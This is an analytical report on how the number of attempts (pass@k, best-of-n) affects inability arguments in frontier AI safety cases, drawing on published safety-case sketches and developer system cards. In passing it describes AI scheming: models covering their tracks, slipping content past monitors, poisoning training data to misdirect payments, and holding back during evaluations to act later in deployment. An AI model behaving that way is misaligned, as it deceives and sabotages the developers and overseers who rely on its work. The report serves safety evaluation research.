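# Repeated attempts in AI inability arguments: pass@k, best-of-n and persistent attackers

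## What does an inability argument claim, and where do repeated attempts enter?

An inability argument holds that an AI system is safe to release because it could not cause a given harm even if nobody tried to stop it. To support the argument, developers test a model on tasks that resemble parts of the harm, count how often it succeeds, and take a low enough rate as a sign that it could not cause the harm itself. But the rate depends on how many tries the model gets at each task. A model that fails a task ninety-nine times in a hundred will usually look incapable to an evaluator who runs the task once, but it may still be useful to an attacker who can run it many times.

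Inability arguments usually form part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and aviation and the railways use them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a safety case four components. The first is an objective, such as keeping the system's yearly chance of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The second and third are arguments that the system meets the objective and evidence for those arguments. The fourth is the scope, the conditions under which the rest of the case holds, such as who can use the system and how. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the case persuades them otherwise. The number of tries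 a user gets is a condition of use, so one would expect the scope to include it.

### Inability and safeguards

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the safety arguments a developer can make into four families, and illustrates them with reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. The robber could be an infant who cannot walk (inability), the robber could be in jail (control), the robber could be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm could vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). Only the inability argument depends on neither safeguards nor good character. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) states the same idea formally, as the claim that the system is "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards".

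Clymer and colleagues want this claim to hold even if the developer published the model for anyone to download, or someone ran it on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. A developer therefore cannot support an inability argument by capping the number of requests each user may send, since a cap is a safeguard and belongs in a control argument. Without a cap, the attacker's money and time and any resistance from the target limit the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports experiments in which repeated tries also raised the rate at which users got past a model's refusals, but this does not affect an inability argument, which already assumes the model won't refuse.

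Developers have relied on inability arguments more than their use of the formal term suggests. Buhl and colleagues note that system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models, arguably make such arguments already. They expected early safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to abandon it, as models cross the thresholds at which the claim stops being true. Clymer and colleagues similarly rate the tests behind these arguments as strong on practicality but weak on scalability, meaning that the approach works now but will not work for very powerful systems. A few hundred extra attempts could matter when a model is close to a threshold.

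### How the argument runs

In the version that Clymer and colleagues set out, a developer has to establish six claims:

1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them could not carry out those strategies.
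3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further) to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing while it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies to compete with real users and with the system.

A proxy task is a test task chosen so that failing it indicates inability at the real one. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, the fear is that AI systems might acquire power on their own by earning money and spreading copies of themselves across the internet. The proxy task is to use a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Evaluators can run this test without letting the system attempt the full strategy, and a system that cannot open the account is unlikely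 to build a business. Google DeepMind's dangerous capability tests, as described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), likewise use performance on proxy tasks as evidence of where a model stands relative to a threshold for severe harm.

Claims 3 and 4 concern elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing power. Without elicitation, failure shows very little, since the model may only have needed a better prompt. Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on human demonstrations of the task, the gold standard. A model that still fails after this training probably lacks the ability, or at least cannot succeed in the way the demonstrations show. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successes, gives weaker evidence of inability because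 the model may never produce a success to learn from.

Seeing a model succeed is enough to show that it has an ability, but a developer who claims it lacks one has to argue from failures, and there are always more attempts that nobody made. None of the six claims includes the number of attempts that would be enough.

### "Cannot" as a success rate

Language models produce text by a partly random process, so the same model given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation across 60,000 runs of AI agents on a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. An agent's score on the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero did not remove the variation. They note that most papers still report a score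 from one run per task. An evaluator who writes that a model "cannot" do something has therefore observed how often it succeeded, usually over few attempts, and judged that rate low enough to call it an inability.

Taken literally, "inability" would apply to almost nothing. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that any model which gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, will eventually solve every problem if it can draw unlimited samples. In practice, what matters is which problems it solves within a feasible budget. In their experiments with small models of the time, Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none even with 10,000. An evaluator who ran each problem once would most likely have seen only failures from both families and might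 have reported the same result for both. But, as with Pythia, there are tasks at which a model will keep failing for as long as anyone is likely to keep trying.

### Four ways to count success

An attempt here means one complete run of a model at a task from a fresh start (papers also say run, rollout, trial or sample). *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent acts, reads the result and acts again; in the outer loop, it starts over with an empty memory. Each pass through the outer loop is one attempt, however many actions it includes. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation code that miscounted attempts by treating the individual software checks within a single run as separate attempts. In the paper's small synthetic test, this mistake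 turned scores close to zero into scores close to one.

Suppose each attempt at a given task succeeds with probability p, independently of the other attempts.

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, which is simply p.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Code generation researchers made the measure standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that an early OpenAI model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

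Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed, or p^k. It comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer service agents, which are of little use if they handle a request correctly one day and fail at it the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so gets three in a row right only about 42% of the time. Pass@k and pass^k are equal for one attempt, but with more attempts pass@k rises while pass^k falls.

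Best-of-n means making n attempts and keeping the best one. It requires a verifier, which is whatever the attacker uses to check whether an attempt has worked. If the verifier is always right, best-of-n succeeds whenever any of the n attempts does, so its success rate equals pass@n. With a poor verifier, much of the gain disappears. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a second model solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt. With a hundred attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the official tests to pick the winner, but 44.5% when they kept the attempt to which the model itself had assigned the highest average probability.

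Now suppose a model solves a task 1% of the time. Ten attempts all fail with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.904, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one success. A hundred attempts raise that chance to 63%. They produce one success on average, but more than a third of attackers who made a hundred attempts would have none. About three hundred attempts raise the chance to 95%. The table compares this task with one ten times harder.

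| Attempts | At least one success, p = 1% | At least one success, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Cutting the success rate to a tenth multiplies the attempts an attacker needs by about ten. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on the resources each attempt requires. The same model has a one in ten thousand chance of succeeding twice in a row, so it looks incapable under pass^k, but that measure is irrelevant to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

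These formulas describe one task with a fixed p, so it is a mistake to use the average score of a whole test suite as p. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. They measured 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and retries do little for either kind. Even for a single task, Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate from a limited number of runs into the pass@k formula gives a biased estimate.

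### Where the attempts enter the argument

Repeated attempts enter most obviously at claim 3, that the system fails the proxy tasks. A model with a true success rate of 1% will fail ten attempts in a row about 90% of the time, so ten straight failures hardly distinguish it from a model with no chance at all. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that zero observed successes do not imply a zero probability of success. Long runs of failure can also mislead because the task itself is broken. Anthropic advises that this is the most likely explanation when a leading model fails all of a hundred attempts at a task. A broken task matters more in an inability argument than in ordinary product testing, because the failures it causes count as evidence of safety.

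Retries also bear on claim 4, because running a model again is among the simplest forms of elicitation. Wei and colleagues argue that most audits of leading models ignore much of what a real adversary is free to do. Hacking suits a persistent adversary particularly well, because an intruder can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked and may have a lot of money at stake. Some targets limit retries (a login page may lock the account after a few failures), so the freedom to retry varies from one attack to another.

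Claim 6 is that the red team can compete with real users. Clymer and colleagues frame this in terms of finding strategies, but persistence seems to call for the same comparison. When discussing trustworthiness, they observe that users may collectively put in more effort than evaluators did, a concern that applies beyond trustworthiness. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns that evaluations built around one session and one actor may understate what an organised group can accomplish.

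A safety case, as Clymer and colleagues define it, puts the probability of catastrophe over the whole deployment period below some threshold, such as 0.1%. A capability test measures success per attempt, so relating the two requires an assumption about the number of attempts. Suppose, crudely, that one success at the harmful task is enough for catastrophe and that attackers make a thousand independent attempts during deployment. To keep the chance of any success below 0.1%, the success rate per attempt has to be below about one in a million. An evaluator can't measure a rate that small with even a few thousand runs, so the developer has to infer it from other evidence. The best candidate in Clymer and colleagues' account is what they call a margin of safety, which is evidence that the model also fails much easier versions of the task.

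## What do published safety case sketches say about the number of attempts?

An evaluator can test an inability claim only after someone has chosen the success rate that would disprove it and the number of attempts over which to measure that rate. Researchers have published several inability cases and sketches since 2024. These documents describe the threats and test tasks in detail, but they tend to be vague about the success rate that would disprove the claim, and they mostly do not specify the number of attempts.

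### From a cyber threat to a test score

Goemans and colleagues offer a detailed template for arguing that a model cannot give attackers serious help with hacking. They use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, in which the writer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until there is evidence that bears directly on each. Some steps split a claim into parts, while others replace it with a similar claim that is easier to test. The writer then has to defend the assumption that the replacement is fair. The writer also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

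The top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Below it are risk models, each combining an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. Goemans and colleagues work through one example, in which the system could raise a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. The non-expert would use the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.

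Evaluators can't test this on a real power grid, so the template uses capture-the-flag challenges as proxy tasks. In these challenges, the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One suite covers discovering vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. The last step replaces the claim about the AI system's ability with a claim about a measured result, for example that the AI system did not score above the apprentice baseline on the discovery suite.

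A score above that baseline would therefore defeat the claim. To set the baseline, evaluators need to know how apprentices and non-experts perform with only internet search. Goemans and colleagues would ideally find this out by experiment. They do not specify how many attempts the model gets at each challenge, although that number can change the result of the comparison.

In a hypothetical suite of 20 challenges, apprentices solve 8 on average. A model always solves 5 of them, has a 10% chance of solving each of another 10 on any attempt, and never solves the remaining 5. With one attempt per challenge, the model averages 6, below the apprentice baseline. With four attempts it averages 8.4, above the baseline, and with ten it averages 11.5. A developer could report any of these figures as the model's score.

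The human score also depends on persistence. The template allows an apprentice several weeks for an operation, whereas a volunteer in an experiment might give up after an afternoon. Goemans and colleagues concede that study participants may not have the same motivations and practical constraints as real attackers. If evaluators let the model retry but limit the humans to one short session, the model will look more dangerous than it is, and the reverse will make it look safer.

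### Where an attempt count would fit

The template requires the developer to argue that the performance threshold is adequate, meaning that it separates scores by how useful the system would be to real attackers. An attempt count seems to fit most naturally here. If an attacker can try each step ten times, a threshold for single-attempt scores has to be low enough to allow for that. Goemans and colleagues already recommend conservative thresholds to protect against improvements that evaluators did not foresee. But a developer can't tell whether a threshold is conservative enough to cover retries without estimating how much retries would add.

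An attempt count could also go into the description of the evaluation. Goemans and colleagues distinguish fully automated tests, automated tests in which a person may give hints or make adjustments, and experiments that measure how much the system helps human participants. For the human experiments, they ask whether participants are as determined as a real attacker would be, which is the closest the template comes to a requirement about persistence. In an automated test, the counterpart of determination is the number of times the evaluator restarts the model after it fails.

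The developer must also show that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model. Goemans and colleagues define ordinary under-elicitation as evaluators putting in less effort than the attacker in the risk model foreseeably could. A non-expert who can run a program once can run it a hundred times, so by this definition a test with one run per challenge is probably inadequate. Ideally, they would also have evaluators continue until no known approach will predictably bring large improvements, and known approaches would include retries. But the techniques they list as typical of thorough elicitation are prompts, tools, supporting software and fine-tuning, so a developer could use all of them and still report single-attempt scores.

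The template does limit attackers' resources, which indirectly limits their attempts. The non-technical novice, the technical non-expert, the apprentice and the more experienced "practitioner" can each spend up to $1,000, so they differ mainly in skill. How many attempts that would buy depends on the price of running the model. The technical non-expert has several weeks. A moderately resourced nation-state can spend $1 million to $10 million and several months on an operation, and a well-resourced one up to $1 billion and several years.

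These budgets complicate one of the template's shortcuts. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a system that cannot enable these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. But a state with $10 million can pay for ten thousand times as many attempts as a non-expert with $1,000, so a success rate too low to help the non-expert might be high enough for the state. The model adds less to the state's abilities because the state already employs skilled hackers, but a developer would have to argue this separately.

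Goemans and colleagues recognise part of the problem in their suggestions for further research. Their template measures whether AI makes an attacker more skilled, and they want later work to consider whether it also makes attacks larger or more frequent. The apprentice baseline does not capture the danger from an attacker who gains no new skills but can launch a thousand times as many attacks.

### What success rate would defeat the claim?

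In the cyber template, evaluators can at least compare the model with human hackers. A standard is harder to find when the attacker is the AI system itself. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) discusses systems that covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. It sets out two inability arguments a developer could make: that the system is unable to scheme, or that its scheming could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if nobody tried to prevent it.

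Balesni and colleagues break capability testing into four steps. First, evaluators graph the capabilities that lead to the harm and how they depend on one another. Second, they choose tasks that measure these capabilities. Third, they run each task and translate the result into "a probability that the model can solve this task". Finally, they combine these probabilities into an overall probability that the model has the dangerous capability. Balesni and colleagues say that in practice evaluators rarely make every step explicit and usually assign no explicit probabilities.

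"A probability that the model can solve this task" could mean either the success rate per attempt or the evaluator's confidence that the model has the ability at all. After one genuine success in a hundred runs, the estimated success rate is 1%, but the evaluator can be practically certain that the model is able to solve the task. If a harm requires two such abilities, multiplying the success rates gives one in ten thousand, while multiplying the confidence levels gives a number close to one. The first result applies to an attacker who gets one try at the whole sequence, and the second to an attacker who can repeat each step until it works.

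When the model never solves a task, Balesni and colleagues suggest breaking it into smaller steps to estimate a success probability above zero. They also cite a critique of one such method.

Balesni and colleagues give a worked example that reports a measured success rate but sets no cutoff. An AI company plans to let an agent prepare data for training other models, and the agent can do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. The risk is that the agent might poison the data so that the models trained on it misdirect payments. Evaluators simulate the deployment and instruct the agent to carry out the attack, which succeeds about half the time. The underlying model also triggers many more general tests for harmful capabilities. Balesni and colleagues judge the success rate "significant enough" to expect that the agent could poison the data in the real deployment, so they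 abandon the argument that it is unable to cause harm.

Hardly anyone would dispute this at 50%, but the example gives no guidance for an agent that succeeds 1% of the time. The safety claim covers a year of use. Suppose the agent prepares one dataset every working day, about 250 a year, and tries to poison each one. If it succeeds 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of poisoning at least one dataset. At 0.1%, the chance is still 22%. To keep it below 1%, the success rate per dataset must be below about one in 25,000. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that no failed attempt leads the company to shut the agent down. A real company might well notice a failed attempt, but an inability argument has to hold even if it doesn't.

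Balesni and colleagues do consider the number of opportunities when they discuss whether a system *would* try to cause harm. They imagine testing an agent in 1,000 situations designed to tempt a system with bad intentions, and they warn that a scheming system might act on only one opportunity in 10,000. It could then pass the evaluation and still act during deployment, which lasts longer. Such a system would behave well in all 1,000 situations about 90% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a system that tries at every opportunity and succeeds once in 10,000, so the inability argument should include this warning too.

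Buhl and colleagues express the cutoff as capability red lines. In their sketch, the developer consults experts on where to draw the lines, then presents evidence that the system does not cross them. Elsewhere in the paper, they say a developer must justify such thresholds by arguing that a system below them is safe enough to deploy as intended. This would be difficult without an estimate of the number of attempts for the system in the sketch, which anyone with a free online account can use.

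The sketch includes a margin for improvement after release. The margin covers some additional training and a year of expected progress in prompting and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues could have treated retries the same way, by stating how many attempts the margin allows and requiring a new case if cheaper computing lets attackers make more.

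### Failing the tests and lacking the ability

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) uses an inability argument to conclude that the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing this argument from outside the company, and described the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The closest precedent they knew of was work by the AI evaluation organisation METR on Anthropic's risk reports. Unlike METR, they had only limited contact with the developer. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had intended it only as research.

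According to the reviewers, DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation. Test results indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other. Five tests measured stealth, for instance by having the model cover its tracks or get prohibited content past a monitor. Eleven tested situational awareness, though nine of these depended on whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task.

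Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged the evidence by how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claims that the model did not "robustly exhibit" top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and that current models do not "reliably display" the behaviours in the awareness tests. They found only weak support for the claims the safety case needs, which are that the model lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use. Their main reasons were that the tests are narrow and examine the model largely on its own, while a deployed agent also has tools, memory and other software.

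The number of attempts adds another reason, because a model that covers its tracks in one run out of twenty can do it, though not reliably or robustly. The claims with moderate support are therefore compatible with a model that has the ability and occasionally uses it successfully. The reviewers touch on this in one of their early doubts, which is that DeepMind assumes a model either can scheme or cannot, when in practice its capability might be partial.

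They also object that the pass rate used as the threshold for situational awareness "may be too low because it was set arbitrarily". If a model counts as aware once its success rate exceeds the threshold, retries make a threshold that is too high a concern as well, because a model could count as lacking an ability that it shows every few runs. A developer therefore needs to justify the threshold, and could do so by basing it on the number of attempts the model will have in deployment.

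DeepMind acknowledged that AI agents may get more opportunities to cause harm than humans do and may therefore need less stealth. Of the doubts in the case, this is the closest to the problem of repeated attempts. Top human-level stealth is a standard for a person who expects to get away with sabotage once or a few times. A system that works in many places at once could be worse at hiding each time and still succeed somewhere. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend either a lower threshold for stealth or a stronger argument about oversight. They also note that the case does not specify how many copies of the model would be running, so nobody can estimate the number of opportunities.

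The reviewers cite two accidents to dispute DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, but these accidents also make a single success look more serious. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. Each disaster came from one change that got past ordinary checks, so a saboteur with similar access would have needed to succeed only once.

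In one of the stealth tests, according to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, DeepMind found that current models could sway people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The reviewers count this test as weak evidence against DeepMind's conclusion, partly because it measures persuasion more than stealth. Balesni and colleagues abandoned an inability argument over a success rate in the same range, but their simulation copied the particular deployment they were worried about, whereas DeepMind's test was one of several proxy tasks. The two judgements can therefore be consistent, but checking this would require knowing what success rate, on which tasks, DeepMind would have accepted as disproof.

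The wording of DeepMind's claim makes this harder. The paper's abstract says "almost certainly incapable", but the diagram of the argument says the model "could not" cause severe harm. Neither phrase is a success rate, and "almost certainly" expresses confidence in an absolute claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a weather forecast to explain the difference between a claim and confidence in it. A forecaster may predict sunshine all day and, going by past performance, be right 95% of the time. The 95% describes how far to trust the forecast and isn't part of the forecast. Similarly, a developer can make a very strong claim with less confidence, or a weaker claim, such as a limit on the probability of a certain amount of harm, with more confidence.

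Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated that a developer would need 99.3% confidence in every component of a seven-component fragment of the cyber template to have 95% confidence in the fragment, assuming that the components are independent and that all of them have to be true (0.993^7 is about 0.95). They doubt that developers could reach 99.3% confidence in judgements about uncertain future events, and they expect a whole safety case to be harder still.

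How often attackers will try is one of those uncertain future events. If a developer leaves it out, the calculation treats it as certain. If the developer instead adds it as an eighth component, and is 80% sure that attackers will not make more attempts than the evaluation covered, confidence in the fragment falls from 95% to about 76%. If attackers do make more attempts, they might still fail, so the claim could still be true, but the argument would no longer support it.

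### Unreliable is not the same as unable

Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report makes a different kind of claim, that its Claude Opus 4 model is "unreliable" at complex tasks. The difference between unreliability and inability can matter a great deal when judging whether a model is dangerous, even though it may not matter when deciding whether to give the model a job.

An unreliable model has a low pass^k. A model is unable to do a task, for practical purposes, only if its pass@k is low for as many attempts as the attacker can make. Such a model is also unreliable, but many unreliable models can still do the task. The data-poisoning agent imagined by Balesni and colleagues succeeds about half the time. If its attempts are independent, its pass^10, the chance that ten attempts all succeed, is about 0.1%, which is far too low for a job like running payroll. Its pass@10, the chance that at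 least one of the ten succeeds, is 99.9%, so Balesni and colleagues were right to treat it as capable of harm.

"Unreliable" also covers a wide range of success rates. A model that completes a complex task four times in five is unreliable, and so is one that completes it once in a million attempts. The second might support an inability argument, but only if the argument states the success rate and estimates how many attempts there will be.

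A model that is unreliable at a dangerous task may not stay unreliable if people misuse it. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes, and an unreliable model produces them. So if a developer reports that a model sometimes completes a dangerous task, others may be able to train it to succeed more often.

Unreliability does reduce the danger in some cases. Some harms need a long series of successes with no chance to repeat a failed step. In other cases, the attacker can't tell which attempts have worked. For sabotage by the model itself, the most important factor is probably that a failed attempt can expose the model. Balesni and colleagues observe that an AI system mostly couldn't learn from its failures and try again, because people would probably catch it. A model that fails in half its sabotage attempts might therefore never get to make a second one.

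This is a good reason to worry less about an unreliable saboteur, but it depends on somebody noticing the failure and stopping the model. An inability argument has to hold even if nobody notices. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found a similar confusion in DeepMind's safety case, which DeepMind calls an inability argument even though it relies on human oversight to explain why a model would need so much stealth. An argument that relies on people to catch failed attempts is a control argument, and it needs evidence of how often they catch them.

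## How many attempts do developers and evaluators run and report?

To judge whether an unreliable model is also unable to do harm, a reader needs to know how many attempts it made and how many succeeded. Developers publish these figures mostly in system cards. When recent cards state the number of attempts per task, it ranges from four to a few dozen. A developer may score one test by the model's average attempt and another by its best. Developers rarely explain how they chose the number of attempts or the scoring method.

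### Ten, twelve and thirty attempts

In 2025, Wei and colleagues compared how many attempts several evaluators used. The British and American government AI safety institutes used k = 10 in their 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 model. Anthropic used k = 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI used k = 12 for o3 and o4-mini. Academic hacking benchmarks used fewer attempts (five for NYU CTF, three for Cybench) or did not repeat attempts. Most of these evaluators used much the same kind of capture-the-flag challenge, so different attackers can't explain this spread.

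OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes more than a hundred public challenges at high-school, collegiate and professional level. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", but gives no reason for choosing 12. By this measure, o3 completed 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the collegiate ones and 59% of the professional ones.

The four extra runs make the estimate less noisy, but the result depends on how the evaluators use them. Suppose a model succeeds in one of its 16 runs. The standard method calculates the probability that 12 runs picked at random from the 16 include the successful one, which gives a pass@12 of 75%. The formula for independent attempts, with a success rate of one in sixteen, gives 54%. If "the best set" means that the evaluators picked the most favourable 12 runs, the score is 100%. OpenAI probably used the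 standard method, as Wei and colleagues did in their own experiments, but its wording is ambiguous.

OpenAI concluded that neither model met its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, partly because neither could "sufficiently succeed" in the professional challenges. OpenAI did not state what completion rate would have been sufficient. Readers can infer that 59% with twelve attempts was too low, but not whether 80% would have changed the conclusion.

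The company's better evidence came from two simulated networks. It ran 30 trials on a network resembling a small online retailer's and 16 on a simpler one, in each of three configurations. The model received only the goal in the first, a rough plan as well in the second, and part of the code for a solution in the third. In the first two configurations, which OpenAI scored by pass@12, no model solved either network. A single success in the 30 trials would have produced a pass@12 of 40%, so a score of zero means that all 30 failed. Reporting that count would have been more informative than reporting 0% at pass@12.

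OpenAI scored the runs with solution code by pass@1, so its charts show single-attempt results next to twelve-attempt results. The mismatch matters little here, because o3 and o4-mini already did well with the code, and more attempts could only have raised those scores.

OpenAI also calculates confidence intervals for pass@1. It warns that its method can make them too narrow when a model has had few attempts at a task and nearly always fails, which is the kind of result an inability argument relies on.

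### Best attempt or average attempt?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports hacking results at pass@30. Opus 4 solved 12 of 15 challenges on web applications, 8 of 22 on cryptography and 2 of 4 on networks of several machines. Anthropic concluded that the models did not have catastrophically risky cyber capabilities, for which its policy set no formal threshold.

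Anthropic doesn't explain the choice of thirty, but it discusses how persistence matters for different kinds of attack. Attackers can rehearse an attack on a web application locally and lose little if it fails, so even a model with a moderate success rate could help them. Real servers resist repeated intrusion attempts, so Anthropic thinks a model would probably have to succeed consistently against vulnerable server software to be of much use. For the network challenges, it cautions that success over many attempts may not directly help a novice who needs the model to do everything, though it could help an expert. These remarks would justify a different metric for each category, but Anthropic used pass@30 for all of them.

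Anthropic departed from this practice in a test of difficult "creative biology" questions. Opus 4's mean score was 0.45, but taking the best of thirty answers to each question raised it to 0.81. For Sonnet 4, the scores were 0.37 and 0.74. Anthropic said it preferred the mean because the answers are hard to verify and an adversary could not tell which ones were correct, a clearer reason than most developers have given for choosing a metric.

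The reason is sound for an attacker who cannot rank the answers, since picking one at random would do no better than average. A real attacker might be able to rank them to some extent, for example by checking where they agree or by asking a specialist. The useful score would then lie between 0.45 and 0.81. Anthropic published both figures, so readers can judge where.

The choice also affected the comparison with earlier models. Anthropic treated performance similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence against a large increase in capability. Sonnet 3.7's mean was 0.41, and Opus 4's was only 0.04 higher. Opus 4's best-of-thirty score was nearly double Sonnet 3.7's mean, but most of that difference comes from the extra attempts.

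### Thresholds that fix a success rate

A developer can avoid choosing a number of attempts by setting a success rate per attempt. An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models, did this for autonomy. A model reached the threshold if it could do half of a set of autonomous tasks at least 10% of the time each, so its average success rate across the whole set could be as low as 5%. At 10% per attempt, someone who tries a task ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, so this standard accounts for persistent actors fairly well.

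By May 2025, Anthropic was tracking different abilities, with a checkpoint for software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours and a higher threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In one test for the checkpoint, the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic would rule out the ability only if fewer than 20% of attempts reached a set level of quality. Opus 4 reached that level in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so the company no longer considered the test able to rule out the ability.

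For a set of 42 hard software repair problems, the threshold was an average pass rate above 50% over ten runs. Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average, or 40%. Anthropic based this threshold on its requirement that a model "reliably complete a majority" of the longer tasks. The minimum average had risen from 5% to 50%. The tasks are different, so the increase doesn't prove that the company became more lenient, and it is reasonable to expect reliability from a system that might replace an employee. But a model could fall far short of the threshold and still solve most of the problems if someone ran it repeatedly.

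Anthropic reports both averages and best runs in its tests for the higher threshold. In one test, Opus 4 had to speed up a small program for training language models, and the test's threshold was an average fourfold speedup. The model averaged just under threefold, although some runs exceeded fourfold. In another test, on training a simulated four-legged robot, one run crossed the test's threshold while the rest generally stayed below it. Anthropic judged the model to be below the higher threshold overall.

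The case for averages is weaker here than in biology. Anyone can time a program, so a company could run the model thirty times and keep the fastest version. The best run is therefore probably a better guide than the average to what the model would contribute to AI research. But Anthropic's overall conclusion had other support. None of the four researchers who tried the model thought it could fully replace a junior colleague. The model also scored 0.355 on a second set of research tasks, and Anthropic needed a score below 0.6 to rule the ability out.

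*RepliBench* (2025), a UK AI Security Institute benchmark for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself without human help, reports pass@10. Its scores are easy to overrate because a model that succeeds in only 6.7% of attempts at a task has an even chance of solving it within ten. That rate is below the 10% that Anthropic's early policy required.

### What the 2026 documents report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops the company's internal capture-the-flag test because models had become too good at it for the scores to be informative. The replacement tests count attempts in several ways.

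ExploitBench contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, a JavaScript engine used in web browsers, and tests how far a model can get in exploiting each. OpenAI gives the model five attempts per vulnerability and records 16 possible signs of progress. If any attempt gains full control of the program, the vulnerability earns full credit. Otherwise, the score is the share of signs that appeared in at least one attempt. A model that showed six signs in one attempt and three new ones in another would score nine out of 16, though no single attempt showed more than six. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspects that the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the result, because in one case Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given and succeeded by recalling another.

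Anthropic has published results on the same 41 vulnerabilities, reporting the highest level a model reached in three trials. The same model would tend to do better under OpenAI's rules because it would get two more tries. The comparison matters commercially as well as for safety, because Anthropic also names ExploitBench among the tests on which Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5.

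OpenAI reports more fully on SRE-Bench, a set of 262 compiled programs that the model has to reverse-engineer. OpenAI gives pass@1, pass@4 and the total text the model generated over the four trials. At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% of the programs and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%. Astra used about a quarter as much output. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, OpenAI plots success against output instead of the number of attempts.

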